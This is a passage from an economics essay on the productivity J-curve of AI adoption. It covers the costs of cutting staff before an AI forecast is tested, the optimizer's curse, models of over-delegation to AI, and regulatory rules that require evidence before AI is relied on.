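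Suppose the wholesaler must clean up its supplier records and rewrite its approval rules before new software can save it work. Its clerks normally process 9,000 invoices in 900 hours a month, or ten an hour. For six months they work an extra 180 hours a month on these changes, so the wholesaler pays for 1,080 hours a month and still gets 9,000 invoices processed. Measured productivity falls to 8.3 invoices an hour. Once the changes are finished, 9,000 invoices take 720 hours, and measured productivity rises to 12.5 an hour.

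The clerks never became slower at processing invoices. In the 180 hours a month they spent on the redesign, they could have processed another 1,800 invoices. If we value the redesign at that amount, their productivity stayed at ten invoices an hour. The later figure of 12.5 is slightly too high because it leaves out the 1,080 hours spent on the redesign. If the new process lasts three years, those hours add 30 a month, which brings the total to 750 hours a month, or 12 invoices an hour.

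| Period | Hours paid per month | Invoices per hour, as measured | Invoices per hour, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 10 | 10 |
| During the redesign | 1,080 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Afterwards | 720 | 12.5 | 12 |

The last column applies only if the redesign works. If it fails and the clerks go back to 900 hours a month, they wasted 1,080 hours, and 8.3 was an accurate measure.

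### The model

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same kind of correction for a whole economy. Standard growth accounting starts from this equation:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. F describes how capital and labor combine, and A is total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of both. The model adds intangible capital to each side:

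Y + φI = A* × F*(K, U, L)

On the left, I is new investment in intangible capital and φ is its value per unit, so φI is the output that statisticians miss. On the right, U is firms' existing stock of intangible capital, an input that statisticians also miss. A* is true productivity.

Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same research, gives a simple formula for how true and measured productivity growth are related:

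g* = (1 − η) × g + η × (i − k)

Here g* is true productivity growth, g is measured productivity growth, η (eta) is the share of intangible investment in total output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of the capital stock. The formula assumes that the stocks of intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate.

Suppose η is 5% and true productivity grows by 1% a year. In an early year, firms increase their intangible investment by 40% while capital grows by 4%. The last term is then 1.8 percentage points, and measured productivity falls by about 0.8%. In a later year, intangible investment stays level while capital again grows by 4%, and measured productivity rises by about 1.3%.

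Under the formula, intangible investment, however large, causes a dip in measured productivity only if it is growing faster than capital. Syverson estimates that each dollar of research and development comes with perhaps another dollar of intangible capital, yet this hardly distorts measured productivity because rates of research investment have been stable for decades. A company that has spent the same share of its budget on AI training and redesign for years therefore can't attribute a recent drop in productivity to uncounted investment.

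### Computers and electric motors

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that if official statistics had counted the intangible capital related to computers, American total factor productivity would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Most of the difference comes from software. Syverson gives 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware, both for 2016. The hardware error built up over almost 50 years. Spread evenly over that time, the whole 15.9% comes to about 0.3% a year.

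Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock-market prices to estimate the value of unrecorded assets. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the excess may reflect intangible capital. In earlier research, each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. They assumed $10, which implies $9 of intangible capital for every dollar of computer capital, and also tried values as low as $2.

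The method is reasonable over decades, but it treats investors' expectations as evidence that an asset exists. If investors are too optimistic about companies that buy computers, the method counts their optimism as capital. Anyone who used today's share prices to measure the intangible capital behind AI would be relying on the same forecasts they wanted to check.

Counting intangible capital also fails to explain why productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004. Syverson finds that it makes the American slowdown slightly worse. Some economists suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of computers, but such an error could explain the slowdown only if the statistics began to understate growth by more when the slowdown began.

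Electricity is the classic example of a long delay. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David described how factory owners at first gained fairly little from electric motors because they replaced only their steam engines and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story buildings. Syverson adds that more than half of American manufacturing plants still had no electric power in 1919, 30 years after engineers had standardized alternating-current systems.

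A factory owner who correctly predicted in 1890 that electricity would transform manufacturing, and dismissed workers that year because of the prediction, would have been short of staff for decades. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using it without a new building. David's history is also about a technology that succeeded. Many others lost money at first and never became profitable, but historians rarely present those as examples of delayed returns.

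### AI in American factories

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 28,500 plants on their use of AI in 2021. It covered uses such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI.

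Plants that used more AI produced more, but mainly because they were larger. Among plants of similar size, industry, age, management and equipment, total factor productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The estimate is only just statistically significant.

This comparison could still be misleading, because plants that use AI may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. Their variable was whether managers named a lack of AI expertise when asked what had prevented or delayed AI use. About 12% did. Plants whose managers did not name it used 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their output per worker was about 6% lower.

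If AI is the only reason for that 6%, dividing it by 0.083 gives the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use. The researchers did this in logarithms and found a loss of 54% for output per worker and 44% for total factor productivity.

The division multiplies both a small difference and any error in it by about 12. If plants that reported no shortage of expertise were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, the method would attribute a loss of about 11% to AI. This is plausible, because a manager who names missing expertise may have looked into AI carefully, and careful managers may run more productive plants.

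McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where the answers did not predict AI use: workshops that make products to order, and firms with a single plant. If the answers affected productivity only through AI, they should make no difference in these groups, and the researchers found no significant difference. But both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%, so the check provides only limited reassurance.

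Even if the method is sound, the 44% loss applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the expertise, not to the average plant. Plants that were sure to benefit would have hired experts if necessary, and plants with no use for AI would have ignored it however many experts they had, so neither group affects the estimate. The plants that do affect it make up about 3% of the sample. They were much less likely than average to have digitized their information, so their AI systems probably had less data to learn from. The researchers don't consider the loss representative and present it as one piece of evidence among several.

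An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues put the loss at more than 60 percentage points. The December version has the same underlying estimate, −0.587 in logarithms, and changes only the conversion to a percentage. The correct figure is 44%.

### Older plants and lost practices

Plants at least 25 years old had much larger productivity losses than younger ones. McElheran and colleagues found that when older plants adopted AI, they tended to abandon management practices that had worked well. Frontline employees reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. In the December version of their paper, they attribute roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss to such changes.

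The April draft used the same estimates but put this share at one third, which is probably the better figure. The December version compares a 32% loss from abandoned practices with a total loss of 68%. But successive percentage losses don't add, so the share depends on which is counted first. If the abandoned practices come first, they reduce productivity from 100 to 68 and other causes then reduce it to 32, so the practices account for 32 of the 68 points lost. If the other causes come first, the practices account for only about 15. Using logarithms gives about a third in either order. Both drafts' shares also depend on how much good management raises productivity, which the researchers took from other studies, including an experiment in Indian factories.

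### How much the survivors recovered

To study changes over time, McElheran and colleagues used a second dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Between 2012 and 2017, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity. Between 2017 and 2021, firms that already used AI grew faster than others. Each standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in output per worker over the four years.

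These results fit a J-curve, but the rise is much smaller than the dip. The two productivity measures aren't quite the same, so we can't directly subtract one from the other. Still, a gain of 0.3% over four years would offset only about a sixth of a 2% loss. The study shows that growth improved after the early losses, but it doesn't show that the average adopter came out ahead.

The later figures also include only firms that stayed in business. Suppose ten firms of equal size adopt AI, eight grow by 5% and two close. The survivors' sales rise by 5%, but the group's total sales fall by 16%. Firms without AI also close, so the bias depends on whether adopters closed more often than non-adopters. McElheran and colleagues warn that their estimates of later growth are probably somewhat too high.

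The researchers' equation implies that AI use was associated with lower productivity from 2012 to 2017 only at firms older than about 13 years, though that age is uncertain. A dip in productivity is therefore not inevitable, and a young company losing money on AI has less reason to consider the loss normal.

The manufacturing study can't show how large the dip will be for today's office AI, because its performance data end in 2022 and its survey took place before companies could use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The dip may be smaller, particularly when the AI only assists people, because an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a system that inspects metal parts has to fit into a production line. It may be just as large when a company reorganizes a whole department around AI agents.

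### Uncounted investment and lost output

The two papers share an author, Brynjolfsson, but stress different causes of the dip. In the 2021 model, firms produce something valuable that statisticians don't count. McElheran and colleagues emphasize real disruption. They found that plants adopting AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Profits also fell by about $11 million per plant in the instrumental-variable estimate, roughly what an average plant earned in total.

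The wholesaler could have either problem. If its clerks spend the extra 180 hours a month on a redesign, they are building an asset that better accounting would show. If they spend those hours struggling with confusing new software, the wholesaler has lost the time, however it keeps its accounts. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because people can learn something useful while they struggle.

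Of the two causes, uncounted investment should stop when the redesign ends, and the manager can ask to see what it has produced. Disruption has no natural end date and may get worse if customers leave or experienced staff resign. The wholesaler has to pay for 1,080 hours of work a month in either case. It can't pay wages with intangible capital, so a sound investment can still fail if the company runs out of money during the dip.

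### Telling a dip from a failure

Early losses are very weak evidence about whether a project will succeed. Suppose that 80% of sound AI projects lose money in their first six months, as do 90% of projects that will eventually fail. A director who initially gives a project a 50% chance of being sound should lower that estimate only to 47% after seeing a loss. The loss is therefore neither a good reason to cancel the project nor a sign of progress.

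A record of how people spend their time is more informative. If the wholesaler's clerks spend 900 hours on invoices and 180 on the redesign, the J-curve is a possible explanation. If they spend all 1,080 hours on invoices, nobody is building the asset that is supposed to produce returns later. The same is true of a company that has bought AI licenses but spent nothing on training, data or new procedures.

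A sound project should also show partial results before it is complete. Once the clerks have cleaned up the records of a third of the suppliers, invoices from those suppliers should take less than the usual six minutes, even if the department's total hours are still high. If those invoices still take as long as the others, cleaning up the remaining records probably won't help much.

A company with several offices can test the J-curve explanation by introducing the technology at different times in different offices. If the explanation is right, the offices that started first should recover first, and each should follow a similar path measured from its own start date. Leaving out offices that gave up would repeat the error of studying only surviving firms. The comparison also needs some offices that haven't started, because a busy season or a new competitor could affect all the offices at once.

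If productivity rises a year after a company redesigns its work around AI, the cause may be a better model from the vendor rather than the redesign. This was less of a problem with electric motors. A company that had waited a year might have had the same gain without the losses. Offices that start late with the new model show how much of the improvement was available without the earlier investment.

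Managers can make all of this evidence more convincing by predicting how deep the dip will be and when it will end, because without a date the J-curve is compatible with any amount of losses. The wholesaler's director might predict 8.3 invoices an hour for six months and at least 11 by the ninth month. If productivity is still 8.3 in the ninth month, the forecast was wrong, even if the director has a good explanation.

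### What American productivity figures show

The same ambiguity affects the national debate. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson argued that a take-off in productivity from AI was now visible. He cited revised official figures that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output stays the same, fewer workers means more output per worker, but the revision removed about 403,000 jobs from an economy with roughly 160 million, so by itself it raises output per worker by at most about a quarter of a percent. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, and wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

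Later figures haven't ended the disagreement. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports strong growth in output per hour at businesses outside farming. The 3.6% is an annual rate, so the increase during the quarter was about 0.9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1% rise over the year to the third quarter, so growth in the other three quarters averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6%.

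Quarterly productivity figures also change after publication. In August, Newsroom America reported a first estimate of 1.4% growth for the second quarter. By November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That revision is larger than most plausible estimates of what AI adds in a single quarter.

Even an accurate figure would not show what caused the growth. Output per hour can rise because companies buy more equipment, or because they stop hiring beginners, who produce less than experienced staff. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes strong productivity alongside weak hiring. Total factor productivity accounts for the amount of equipment, but it is published late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not release its 2025 results, in the *Total Factor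 Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, until November 2026.

An AI J-curve can explain low productivity growth as investment and high growth as the return on it. If the returns have begun, the model also implies that official figures now overstate true growth. To test this, economists would need to know which industries invested in AI and when, and whether those that started earliest are now improving most. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter, which looks discouraging for a sector that has used AI for years, though a single quarter also reflects orders, trade and factory closures. Most executives still report no effect of AI on their own firms' productivity.

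The national figures are even less useful to an individual employer. Productivity could grow by 4% a year because a few companies use AI very well, even if the employer's own project fails.

### Who builds the intangible capital

If the J-curve explanation is right, a company needs more labor during the dip. While the redesign lasts, the invoices and the redesign together take 1,080 hours a month, 180 more than the wholesaler's six clerks normally provide. If the director has already dismissed four of them, the other two can provide only 300 hours, too few for the invoices alone. Even after a successful redesign, the invoices take 720 hours a month, nearly five clerks' work, so the wholesaler could do without only one clerk, and only from the seventh month.

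Losing the clerks' knowledge may matter more than losing their hours. They know which suppliers send two invoices for one delivery and which approval rules everyone ignores, and the new process has to account for both. McElheran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used these notes to improve production. Much of the factory's knowledge came from people on the line. An employer that cuts such people early may dismiss the workers who would have built the intangible capital it is counting on.

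The manufacturing study is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Plants that adopted AI reduced their workforces, and older plants also stopped using practices that draw on frontline knowledge. The data don't show which workers left, so the researchers can't tell whether the plants lost the people who knew most. Some intangible capital can also come from elsewhere. Consultants can redesign a process, and AI systems can already document procedures and clean up data, which may make the dip shorter than it was for earlier technologies. But the consultants and AI systems would still need someone to tell them about the suppliers and the ignored rules.

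Early cuts also make the results harder to interpret. If the wholesaler dismisses four clerks and its losses never end, the redesign may have failed because nobody was left to do it, even though the AI system was good enough. The director may instead conclude that the system was no good, or that the dip is lasting longer than expected.

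## Decision theory: when acting on a forecast pays

One argument for committing to AI before it has proved itself is that reorganizing a department takes months, so a company that starts sooner will benefit sooner. A company that gets its proof in January and then needs nine months to change its procedures gains nothing until October. Meanwhile it pays people for work that AI might have done, and competitors that moved earlier may use their lower costs to win its customers. Models also improve so fast that a staffing plan based on today's test results may be out of date before it takes effect.

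These are good reasons to start early, but most early steps, such as cleaning up data and training staff, don't require dismissing anyone. If a company also wants to cut jobs early, it has to weigh what it gains by acting sooner if the forecast is right against what it loses if the forecast is wrong.

### A support team of 100

Suppose a company employs 100 customer-support agents at $60,000 a year each. It forecasts that an AI system will resolve 60% of customer requests without an agent. The forecast comes true with probability p, and otherwise the system resolves 20%.

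If the company dismisses 60 agents now and the forecast holds, it saves $3.6 million in the first year. If the forecast fails, the team is 40 agents short. Say the company fills the gap with agency staff at $90,000 each ($3.6 million), spends $20,000 apiece on recruiting and training permanent replacements ($0.8 million), and loses $2 million in sales because customers have to wait. These costs total $6.4 million, so the company loses $2.8 million after the savings in wages.

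The company could instead test the system for six months with the full team, then dismiss 60 agents or 20, depending on the result. It would save half a year of their wages, $1.8 million for 60 agents or $0.6 million for 20.

If the forecast is right, cutting now therefore earns $1.8 million more than testing first. If it is wrong, cutting now leaves the company $3.4 million worse off. Cutting now is the better choice only if

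1.8 × p > 3.4 × (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 3.4 / 5.2, or about 65%. The threshold moves a lot with the costs of rehiring and delay:

| Change to the example | Cutting now is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replacements start at once on normal pay, and no sales are lost | 10% |
| A failed forecast costs $6 million in sales instead of $2 million | 80% |
| The test takes three months | 80% |
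| The test takes a year | 44% |
| Testing first loses $1 million in sales to rivals if the AI works | 55% |

A company that could refill the jobs immediately would have little need to test the AI first, because it could undo the cut almost completely. A quick test makes early cuts harder to justify, because waiting for the result delays the savings less. Competition lowers the confidence in AI a company needs to justify cutting early, but by less than one might expect, because rivals that cut early gain an advantage only if their AI works.

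If the forecast holds, testing first costs the company only six months of savings. After the first year, it saves as much each year as it would have without the test. Managers sometimes overlook this when they argue that a test is too expensive because the cut would save $3.6 million every year.

The company could also dismiss 20 agents now and decide about the other 40 after the test, since the system resolves at least 20% of requests in either case. This would save $2.4 million or $1.2 million, depending on the result, and cutting all 60 now would be better only if p exceeded 77%. But the 20% is also a forecast, so the company should have some evidence for it before relying on it.

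### What an irreversible step has to pay for

At a probability of 50%, cutting now has an expected saving of $0.4 million. It is better than doing nothing at any probability above 44%. But testing first has an expected saving of $1.2 million, because the company can find out which forecast is right before it chooses. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value. An irreversible step has to gain enough to make up for the option value it gives up, so between 44% and 65%, cutting now is a mistake even though its expected saving is positive.

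Waiting is valuable here only because the company learns something. Suppose it waited six months without testing and then dismissed 60 agents anyway. If its first-year savings and losses both halved, the expected saving would be $0.2 million, less than if it had cut the jobs at once. The other $1.0 million comes from what the company learns by testing.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment brings immediate benefits, but the company can't recover the cost, and the installed system gains only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs less and gives the company skills that it keeps. If the company runs a pilot or waits, it sees how good AI has become before deciding whether to deploy fully.

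In Tewari's numerical example, AI's capability is 1 today, and an installed system captures 20% of any improvement. If the company expects capability to reach 1.8, deploying now is worth −0.10, a pilot 0.12 and waiting 0.01. If it expects 2.4, deploying now is worth 0.02, a pilot 0.73 and waiting 0.16. Faster expected progress raises the value of all three options, but it raises the pilot's value far more than that of deploying now. If upgrades are easy enough that the installed system captures 80% of the improvement, deploying now is worth 0.36 at an expected capability of 1.8, three times as much as the pilot.

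These values are in arbitrary units, and Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, presents them as illustrations. The model assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it and is indifferent to risk. It treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay, which favors earlier deployment. Most important for an employer, the model covers installing AI, not dismissing people. Many office systems let the buyer switch cheaply to a newer AI model, which is a reason to install them early, but the company can still keep its human agents until it has the results.

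Some losses from an early cut don't appear in a one-year calculation. The company may later lack experienced agents because fewer people started, as can happen after a long hiring freeze. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes this argument mainly from software development and extends it to other fields by analogy.

### Choosing the best of several estimates

The company also has to decide which forecast to believe. If it collects several and acts on the most promising, it will probably be disappointed, even if none of the forecasters exaggerates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that every estimate contains some error, and the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be upward.

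Suppose three vendors offer systems that would each replace the work of 30 agents. The company's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of ten agents. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give the expected disappointment for three equally good options as 0.85 standard deviations. The highest estimate will therefore average 38.5 agents, and a company that dismisses that many will be eight or nine short. If the systems would instead replace the work of 20, 30 and 40 agents, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 5.4 agents. With 30 equally good options, the average disappointment would be about 20 agents.

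Choosing the highest estimate may still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the error is taking the winner's estimate at face value. Commenters on the post compare this to the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder for a job has probably underestimated the cost. Similarly, the vendor that promises the largest saving may simply have made the largest error.

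Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose systems of this kind replace the work of 30 agents on average, with a standard deviation of ten between systems. If the company's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation, it should move each estimate halfway toward 30, so an estimate of 50 becomes 40. It should move noisier estimates further.

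People who choose AI systems by test score face the same problem. *The Leaderboard Lottery* used data modeled on a public ranking of language models and found that the top-scoring model was actually the best in at most 58% of repeated trials with different test questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) compared 100 prompts on 100 test items and found that the winning prompt's score overstated its accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. The study used two small models, but better models don't remove this error, because it comes from selecting the highest score.

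Testing the winner again on fresh cases corrects this simple version of the curse. It may not be enough if a vendor uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened if its system had made the decisions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no method could achieve higher employment than random placement. The standard evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. The optimizing algorithm chose placements for which the predictive model overestimated employment, and the evaluation repeated the same kind of error. Of the 55 papers they examined in one management journal, 53 used this approach. The gains reported in those papers may still be real, and one team whose work they criticized has since established gains with a sounder method.

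### The record of similar plans

A company that considers only one forecast can still be too optimistic. One reason is the planning fallacy. *Backward planning* explains that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) give the example of the Sydney Opera House. The original estimate in 1957 was that it would open in 1963 and cost $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

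Delay is particularly expensive for a company that has already cut staff. If the support system arrives late, replacing the 60 dismissed agents with agency staff costs $450,000 a month. A company that has kept its agents while it waits to test the system postpones savings of at most $300,000 a month, and its customers still get answers.

Reference-class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects, can correct for this fallacy. *Planning for the planning fallacy* credits the method to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Suppose the support company finds 20 earlier launches where the vendor also forecast that AI would resolve 60% of requests, and six of those launches reached that figure. The company's starting estimate of p is then 30%, however convincing its own plan looks. It could reasonably raise this estimate because models have improved since those launches, but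 to justify cutting now, it would have to believe the improvements had more than doubled the chance of success.

The method works only if the reference class is fair. Vendors publish their successes, so a sample of published case studies would make p too high. The company also has to compare the right quantity, which here is how much work the support team's agents no longer have to do. The choice matters because forecasts of test scores have recently been too low, while forecasts of staff cuts have been too high.

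### Models of over-delegation

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) derives the conditions under which replacing an employee with AI minimizes an organization's costs, including the cost of risk. Other theorists have asked why organizations delegate more than these conditions justify. Their models show which conditions are enough to cause this, but not how often it happens.

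*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts from the observation that AI can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same. It compares the AI's knowledge to the supports of a bridge. Half of the spans are two meters long and safe, and half are eight meters long and dangerous. The average span is five meters, so someone who can tolerate six might consider the bridge safe. But a person crossing it spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. In the full model, where the supports are scattered at random, the gaps users encounter are on average twice as long as the average gap. Adding supports shortens the gaps but leaves this ratio unchanged.

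An organization that relies on the simple average will therefore delegate too much. This result assumes that tasks arrive evenly across the range, that the test gives short and long gaps equal weight, and that users can't tell which tasks are unsafe. A test on a random sample of the organization's own work would avoid the error. Users who can recognize the tasks that AI does well can benefit from a system too unreliable to use for everything.

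Over-delegation can also occur when everyone knows exactly how good the AI is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. They bear the effort, while the employer bears most of the harm from mistakes. In the paper's main example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer values saved effort only 30% as much as the worker does.

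Suppose a worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors and the task would take them two points of effort. If they give it to the AI and don't check the result, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points from that but saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 points and gains 0.6 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 2.0. Workers who are good at finding errors have more reason to check, and their use of AI can benefit both them and their employer.

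If the worker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%, they estimate the expected loss from handing over a task at 0.7 points instead of 1.4. A worker who would save one point of effort now delegates the task, though with the correct belief they would have done it by hand. This leaves the worker 0.4 points worse off and the employer 2.3 points worse off. An error of five percentage points is enough to change the decision because the AI's true success rate is only ten percentage points below the worker's.

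A real improvement in the AI from 65% to 70% would have the same effect on the worker's choice. Each unchecked task would do the employer less harm, but more workers would stop checking. The problem would disappear for this kind of delegation once the AI matched the workers' own 75%.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician agreed with experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. These results are consistent with the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present the example as a test of the model.

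*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes workers who overrate an AI and a firm that then buys a more powerful version. The workers want to complete as many successful projects as they can in a fixed time. They spend a set amount of time preparing each project, let the AI attempt it, and decide how long to review the result. The more they trust the AI, the less time they spend reviewing each result and the more projects they start.

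For example, give a worker 100 hours and let each project take one hour to prepare. The formulas in the model then produce these results:

| AI system | True success rate of the AI alone | Rate the worker believes | Projects started | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 | 32 |
| Smaller | 13% | 29% | 62 | 33 |
| Larger | 25% | 50% | 100 | 25 |
| Larger, judged correctly | 25% | 25% | 59 | 37 |

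The larger system is better, but the worker achieves less with it than with no AI because the worker stops reviewing entirely. A manager who counted projects started would see the number more than double. Profit falls even faster than output because the firm pays for the AI on every project, including those that fail.

The paradox arises only when workers greatly overrate the AI and its capability falls in a middle range. In this example, a system that really succeeded half the time wouldn't need review, so overrating it would do no harm. The model also assumes that a failed project only wastes time, which understates the damage if failure means giving a customer a wrong answer. Qi and Wang note that some employers make overreliance more likely by judging staff on how much they use AI.

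### Who gains from an optimistic forecast

The 65% threshold applies to the company as a whole, but the people who make the decision may not share its losses. Suppose an executive receives a bonus of 1% of first-year savings and no penalty for a loss. Cutting now pays the executive $36,000 if the forecast holds and nothing if it fails. Testing first pays $18,000 if the forecast holds and $6,000 if it fails, so the executive does better on average by cutting now whenever p exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 65%, an executive could therefore follow the incentive and harm the company while sincerely considering the forecast a reasonable bet. Conversely, a manager who would be blamed for bad service but not rewarded for savings might keep testing long after the evidence was good enough.

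A vendor that collects the same fee whether its system resolves 60% of requests or 20% also has more to gain than lose from an optimistic forecast. It may lose the renewal if the forecast fails, but a cautious forecast might have lost it the sale. Suppose the vendor guaranteed its forecast by agreeing to cover $2 million of the company's losses from cutting staff too early if the forecast failed. The company's threshold would then fall from 65% to 44%, and the vendor would have a reason to forecast carefully.

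If the forecast is wrong, staff bear much of the loss. The company has dismissed 40 people whose work it still needs. If each takes six months to find a similar job, together they lose $1.2 million in wages, which the company's calculation leaves out. The remaining agents have to deal with the backlog. Customers lose time, which the company counts only when those customers leave.

Early cuts can also harm other companies, even if the AI works as forecast. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers spend part of their income on its products. With the paper's illustrative values, replacing a worker who earns $60,000 saves the employer $42,000 before integration costs but reduces spending on the industry's products by $21,000. If there are ten equal firms, the employer bears only $2,100 of that loss. It will therefore keep replacing workers until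 integrating AI into the next job costs $39,900, but the industry as a whole loses money once that cost exceeds $21,000. Owners and workers would both be better off if all the firms replaced fewer workers.

In the basic version of the model, each firm's most profitable choice is the same whatever the others do, so the model doesn't support the argument that a firm must cut jobs because its rivals are doing so. In an extension where AI also raises output, firms automate further to gain market share, but since they all do so, no firm's share grows. These results depend on displaced workers not quickly replacing their lost income and on owners spending a smaller share of their income on the industry's products than workers do. The model leaves out forecasting errors. If AI saved less than the firms expected, they would lose the same sales for each worker they replaced, with smaller savings to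 offset the loss.

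## Existing rules that demand proof before use

An executive who gains from an optimistic forecast and loses nothing when it fails has little reason to test it first. In a few fields, regulators ask organizations for evidence that an AI system works before they rely on it, and some hospitals collect such evidence voluntarily. These requirements cover particular uses, such as scoring loan applicants or screening job candidates. None would stop the hypothetical wholesaler from dismissing its clerks based on a vendor's projection.

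| Regime | Evidence, and when | Who checks it | If it is missing | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on banks' models | Sound method and accurate predictions, before and during use | The bank's own validators, then examiners | Criticism only if examiners find a more serious problem | Revised in April 2026, and excludes generative AI |
| US memo M-25-21 on agencies' AI | Test results and an impact assessment, before use | The agency itself, which reports to the White House budget office | The agency must stop using the system or waive the requirement | In force, with uneven compliance |
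| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance, before sale | Usually the provider, with public authorities able to check later | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Silent trials in hospitals | Performance on current patients, before doctors see the output | The hospital | The hospital decides | Voluntary, with no formal guidelines |

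### Models in banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered models that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. People who had neither built nor used a model were supposed to validate it by examining its method and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted 20 defaults per 1,000 loans and there were 35, examiners expected the bank to find out why and to correct the model or limit its use.

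The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance, which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, still recommends validation, including for models banks buy. But it doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), because both are new and changing quickly, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). KPMG explains that examiners will criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. A bank may therefore face no consequences for skipping validation alone.

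There are good reasons not to apply the 2011 approach to generative AI unchanged. A vendor can replace a language model several times a year, and each replacement would need a new validation, whereas a credit formula may stay the same for years. Still, the effect in April was that banks had detailed advice on validating a model that estimates defaults, but that guidance had none on validating an agent that approves payments.

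In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework recommends judging a system by what could happen if it fails, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank could assess before deployment. But the law firm also points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of the framework's advice concerns what a bank "may" do.

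Banks will probably have to answer questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, examiners were asking about it in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a list of questions and risk tiers. These questions may prompt a bank to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, even if no rule specifies what results are good enough.

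### High-impact AI in US agencies

Federal agencies have a firmer obligation. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget usually called M-25-21, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

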